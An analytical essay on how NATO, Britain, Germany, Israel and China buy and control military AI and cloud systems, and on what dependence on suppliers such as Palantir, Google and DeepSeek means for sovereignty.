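NATO finalised its purchase of the Maven Smart System on 25 March 2025, six months after setting out its requirements. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), an announcement from NATO's communications and information agency, called this one of the fastest purchases in the alliance's history but gave no price. Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations, bought the system during disputes over tariffs and Ukraine that had led people to question the alliance's future, as Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) observed.

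The system met all of the command's requirements on 22 June 2026 and has full accreditation for NATO's classified network, according to SHAPE's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). SHAPE, the command's headquarters, says the platform supports any AI model, including those from Mistral and Meta. A NATO officer may therefore use a French model inside an American platform. In an exercise that spring, staff used the system to automate the script of events and the imaginary enemy's responses.

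Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* quotes Colonel Arnel David, who directs NATO's Maven team, describing the system as "NATO sovereign-owned with NATO data on NATO servers in NATO data centres". David said his team and its partners had added more than 50 applications in 2025. NATO clearly holds the data and the machines, but "sovereign-owned" is less clear for the software, because a customer can own its installation without having the right to rewrite Palantir's code. AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, reports that two US Army officers, including David, lead the eight-person team. That is normal in an alliance whose top commander is always American, but it makes the claim of independence from Washington less reassuring to sceptical Europeans.

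NATO is choosing its new air command system through a competition. On 7 July 2026 it gave contracts to Anduril, Palantir and the French company Athea. Each will install its product on NATO's networks for tests against realistic missions, and NATO will then choose one, according to NCIA's *NATO accelerates transformation of Air Command and Control with key contract awards* (2026). These tests give NATO much better evidence than a sales demonstration. But NATO will have less bargaining power once it has chosen, because the winner will provide the data foundation for later applications.

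### Britain's agreements with Palantir and Google

Britain has accepted American suppliers more openly than France has. On 18 September 2025 the UK government announced that Palantir would invest up to £1.5 billion in Britain and make London its European defence headquarters (*New strategic partnership to unlock billions and boost military AI and innovation*). The two sides would also look for military work worth up to £750 million over five years, including targeting software, though neither amount was under contract.

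The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement* (2026) records a later, smaller contract, worth £240.6 million, which was signed on 30 December 2025 and runs from April 2026 to March 2029. The ministry awarded it without competition and will pay about £80 million a year for software that supports "live operational decision making" at several levels of classification. Every three months it will check whether the platform is available, whether Palantir answers support requests on time and whether individual programmes get what they need, but not whether Britain could stop using the service.

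Palantir was also advising the ministry on how to buy software. Amin and Geoghegan (2026), in *Revealed*, used freedom of information requests to uncover a review that the company led at about the time it received the contract. The review recommended cutting paperwork, scrutinising new deals less and expanding existing contracts without fresh competition. The ministry rejected only one of its 35 recommendations outright. Some may be sensible, since slow purchasing also hurts small British companies, but an established supplier gains most from expanding existing contracts. By contrast, the American executives in the Army Reserve had instructions to stay out of matters involving their employers.

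In September 2025 Google Cloud (2025) announced a contract to supply the British Ministry of Defence with an air-gapped version of its cloud, on which Google's AI tools are to run. This would keep data inside the country and under the ministry's direct control. The contract is worth £400 million, and Google will hire a specialist team in Britain to manage the technology, according to Horton (2025), in *MOD awards Google Cloud £400 million cloud contract*. The air gap rules out a remote shutdown, but the ministry will still depend on Google's staff to run the system.

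### Anduril and Rheinmetall

Anduril has taken a different approach in Germany, where it offers to manufacture locally. On 18 June 2025, Anduril and Rheinmetall, Germany's largest arms manufacturer, announced plans to build European versions of two Anduril products: Barracuda, a family of cheap missiles, and Fury, an uncrewed jet. They also plan to connect both to Battlesuite, Rheinmetall's software platform, and to explore making solid rocket motors in Europe.

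The companies announced an intention, without naming a customer or a language model. Local production would protect Germany from a sudden stop in deliveries of finished weapons. It would protect against a software dispute only if Rheinmetall could maintain and change the weapons' flight software, and the companies have not published terms giving it that right.

### The sovereignty argument

The argument for European suppliers is that an ally renting American technology can lose access to it. The supplier might object to a military operation, as Microsoft did when it withdrew some services from an Israeli unit, or the US government might order the supplier to stop providing it.

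In October 2026, Ukraine reported that new restrictions on Starshield, SpaceX's military satellite service, had stopped terminals from working on fast-moving platforms, hampering the interceptor drones it uses against Russian attacks. Gray (2026), in *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system*, reports that American officials, Ukrainian officials and Elon Musk gave conflicting explanations. Ukrainian and European officials suspected political pressure because President Trump had just demanded that Ukraine stop hitting Russian oil refineries, but nobody has proved that link. For European defence planners, the uncertainty is itself a problem, because Ukraine could neither prevent the change nor establish who had ordered it.

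Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's business in Britain and Europe, replied that Maven was different. "There are no kill switches," he told Gray, and neither Palantir nor the US government could "reach in and switch it off". He added that customers decide whether Palantir's staff help run the software, and that any such staff would be security-cleared citizens of the country concerned.

Mosley has an obvious commercial interest, but the technical distinction is sound. A Starshield terminal depends constantly on SpaceX's satellites, whereas NATO's Maven runs on NATO's servers. The Anthropic case showed that a developer can have no way to disable an installed copy. If NATO's network has no route back to Palantir, the software should keep running through a dispute.

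Military software such as Palantir's Maven would not keep improving without its supplier's support. New types of sensor may need new connections, and security flaws need repairs. American export law lets the US government restrict military technology, which can include updates and technical help. If a government lost Palantir's support, its officers could probably still plan with Maven a month later, but after a year they might have unrepaired faults, outdated models and no licence renewal. The argument that relying on an American supplier threatens sovereignty is therefore weaker for a sudden cut-off than for a long disagreement.

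Access to data is a separate concern. In April 2026 the head of Germany's cyber command ruled out Maven, saying it was "inconceivable" for a private company's employees to have access to the national military database. Mosley's answer meets this objection if a customer can run the system alone. That customer would need enough skilled staff of its own, and a shortage of such staff is one reason governments hire Palantir.

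British politicians have raised similar worries about civilian services. In June 2026 a parliamentary committee called Palantir's growing role in the public sector an "unacceptable point of weakness", according to UK Parliament's *MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026). The committee urged the government to use a 2027 break clause in Palantir's health service contract. Its main recommendations did not concern the military agreement.

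### What would a European alternative cost?

Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has called Europe's turn away from American technology reckless (Oren, 2026, *Palantir’s clash with Europe exposes the limits of technological sovereignty*). Some officials make a milder case, telling Reuters that no European product matches Palantir's scale and operational experience (*European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*, carried by The Jerusalem Post). NATO's top commander, an American general, said he had yet to find anything that could combine such diverse data as flexibly as Palantir's software.

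The best evidence of the gap between Palantir and the alternatives comes from Germany, which wants its own platform from 2027. A person familiar with its shortlist, which excludes Palantir, told Reuters that the candidates would not match Palantir's software but should provide about 80 per cent of what Germany needs within a year. That is one anonymous estimate, and the importance of the shortfall depends on which functions are missing. Lacking a reliable link between radars and air defences would be much more serious for an army than lacking a better way to produce briefing slides.

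Europe also risks paying for the same thing several times. France is developing Arcadia, a battlefield data platform with several suppliers, and hopes to have a field-ready version by mid-2027. The Netherlands uses some Palantir software and wants a European replacement within two years. The Dutch arms procurement minister, Derk Boswijk, said Europe's knowledge is plentiful but "very fragmented".

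*Europe's Palantir rival has a Berlin problem* (Stanciuc, 2026), which relays a Politico report, describes German officials' reluctance to join Arcadia, a French system. The officials feared replacing dependence on the United States with dependence on France. In internal notes, they warned that Arcadia must not undermine Germany's own platform, but accepted that Germany would still have to share information with the French system. Brussels has refused to fund Arcadia as a project of common interest.

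These accounts support the claim that European platforms are less mature. They don't include comparable prices, so it is plausible but unproven that Europe would pay more. Three countries building three platforms will each bear development costs that Palantir spreads over many customers. But a buyer with a working alternative can use it to bargain over its next Palantir contract, even if it never switches.

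The gap matters less for models, which are the easiest layer to replace. NATO already has Mistral's and Meta's models in Maven, and Meta's open weights would keep working if Meta changed its policy. Europe has a domestic model supplier in Mistral but still lacks a mature one for the platform.

### Israel: foreign clouds and domestic weapons

Israel has capable arms manufacturers and software engineers but no cloud provider on the scale of Amazon or Google. In 2021 it gave those two companies a $1.2 billion contract, Project Nimbus, to supply cloud services to its government, including the defence establishment. Google has said the contract is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military work relevant to weapons or intelligence.

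The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the Israeli military's use of AI tools from Microsoft and OpenAI was nearly 200 times higher in March 2024 than in the week before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The increase may look so large partly because use was low before the attack. OpenAI said it had no partnership with the Israeli military, so soldiers apparently got access to its models through Microsoft's cloud.

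According to the same investigation, soldiers used Microsoft's cloud to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages, then compared the results with targeting systems the military had built itself. An intelligence officer described an error involving an Arabic word that can mean either "payment" or the grip of a grenade launcher. The software used the wrong meaning, and the people checking the translation at first missed the mistake, which could have put somebody on a target list.

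In March 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, had also trained its own language model on about 100 billion words of Arabic, much of it from intercepted conversations. Reservists who worked at large American technology firms helped to build it. Because the unit owned the model, no supplier could monitor it, withdraw it or impose a usage policy, but this also left a model trained on private conversations without outside scrutiny. The report did not establish whether the model was in regular use.

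Israeli manufacturers mainly supply the weapons and command systems. Elbit Systems, the largest private one, provides the army's digital command network, while the state owns Israel Aerospace Industries and Rafael, which makes missiles. The Intercept found in 2024 that the Nimbus rules required the two state-owned manufacturers to buy cloud services from Google and Amazon. American manufacturers usually choose their own suppliers, as Lockheed Martin did. There is little public evidence about which language models the Israeli manufacturers use.

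Israel appears to have foreseen that a company might withdraw its services. In October 2025 The Guardian and its Israeli partners reported that the Nimbus contract forbids Google and Amazon from suspending Israel's access, even if Israel breaks their ordinary terms of service. Microsoft, which was not part of Nimbus, had disabled services a month earlier. If the report is accurate, Google and Amazon could technically do the same but have promised not to. Such a promise can make withdrawal expensive for a company, but it would probably not protect Israel from a US government order, which the companies would have to obey.

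### China: what military-civil fusion means

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese state's policy of linking civilian technology to military needs. Xi Jinping raised it to a national strategy in 2015, and the Communist Party set up a central commission to direct it in 2017. The state funds research with both civilian and military uses, encourages universities to work with the armed forces, and opens more defence contracts to private companies, but it does not make every technology company part of the military.

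Model licences also do little to restrict the army's use of AI. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company whose open-weight models are widely used, at first released them under a licence that prohibited military use. It released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT Licence, which has no such ban. Many developers use that licence for ordinary commercial reasons, so the change is not evidence of a state order. Alibaba has released many of its Qwen models on similarly open terms.

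### What do the procurement records show?

The Chinese armed forces publish some of their requests for bids and contract awards. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a Georgetown University study, examined 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. It found 1,560 different winners, which averaged fewer than two contracts each. State-owned defence groups and research institutes led the list, but many younger private companies also won work. This supports the view that military-civil fusion has widened the supplier base. The study provides little evidence about DeepSeek's R1, which appeared after the period it covers, and most military AI is not generative.

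In October 2025, Reuters found about a dozen tenders from that year in which military bodies mentioned DeepSeek, and only one that mentioned Qwen. It also reported that Norinco, a state arms manufacturer, had presented a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that could carry out support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour. A language model could interpret the crew's orders but would be poorly suited to steering, and Norinco's description didn't specify which tasks DeepSeek handled.

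Research claims need similar care. According to the Reuters investigation, researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours to do the same work. A rate of more than 200 scenarios a second suggests that a conventional simulation did most of the assessing, and that the language model perhaps set up the cases or described the results.

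In June 2025 an American official gave Reuters a much higher count, saying that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the armed forces and affiliated defence organisations. Reuters could not verify the figure. It could be consistent with the dozen tenders, because the official counted references and included more organisations. American officials also had a reason to stress DeepSeek's military links, because Washington was considering restrictions on it.

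Such records have serious gaps:

- A tender shows that somebody wanted a product, and an award that somebody agreed to supply it. Neither shows that the product worked or that soldiers use it.
- The most sensitive purchases are secret, so the public notices may overrepresent office software and research.
- A supplier may mention DeepSeek because the name is fashionable, while another may use Qwen without naming it.
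- A unit that downloads an open-weight model for nothing leaves no purchase record at all.

The records are therefore good evidence that Chinese military bodies have sought systems built on DeepSeek, but they don't show how many have one or whether DeepSeek is more common than Qwen in military use.

### Does state direction give more control?

The three approaches distribute the four powers differently. NATO has its own row here because its arrangement differs so much from France's.

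| Arrangement | Who sets the permitted uses? | Who sees the use? | Who can change or stop the system? | How easily can the customer replace a supplier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France with Mistral | The ministry; Mistral claims no say | The ministry, on its own network | The ministry can stop it; Mistral trains new versions | Foreign models are available, but few European ones |
| NATO with Palantir | NATO, within unpublished contract terms | NATO, and Palantir's staff if NATO admits them | NATO can stop it; Palantir controls major updates | Models fairly easily; the platform with difficulty |
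| Israel with American clouds | Largely Israel, if the reports about Nimbus are right | Israel; the providers see accounts and volumes | Both; Google and Amazon have reportedly promised not to suspend access | Slowly for clouds; its own language model reduces one dependence |
| China with open-weight models | The party and the armed forces | The armed forces, on their own machines | The armed forces, which can also fine-tune the weights | Models easily; advanced chips with difficulty |

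China's government has the most complete control over how models may be used. A Chinese developer could hardly challenge the defence ministry in open court and win, as Anthropic did in California. But much of the armed forces' power over an installed model comes from open weights, which any government can obtain. The French ministry or the Pentagon could gain the same technical freedom by running DeepSeek's models on an isolated network, though they would have to worry about hidden flaws.

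State direction helps less with chips. Reuters found Chinese military-linked researchers citing NVIDIA's A100 processor in patents and papers, even though the United States had restricted its export to China in 2022. Some may have bought the chips before the restrictions. Chinese suppliers increasingly offer Huawei's processors instead, which reduces exposure to US restrictions but increases dependence on one domestic company. The Chinese government can order Huawei to supply the army first, but that would not give Huawei a factory able to make better chips.

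China's armed forces still need private engineers to train the next model. The state can direct those engineers towards military work, but it may learn less from them about the models' weaknesses if suppliers fear that objecting will look disloyal. A Chinese company with doubts like Anthropic's would have even more reason than an American one not to voice them.
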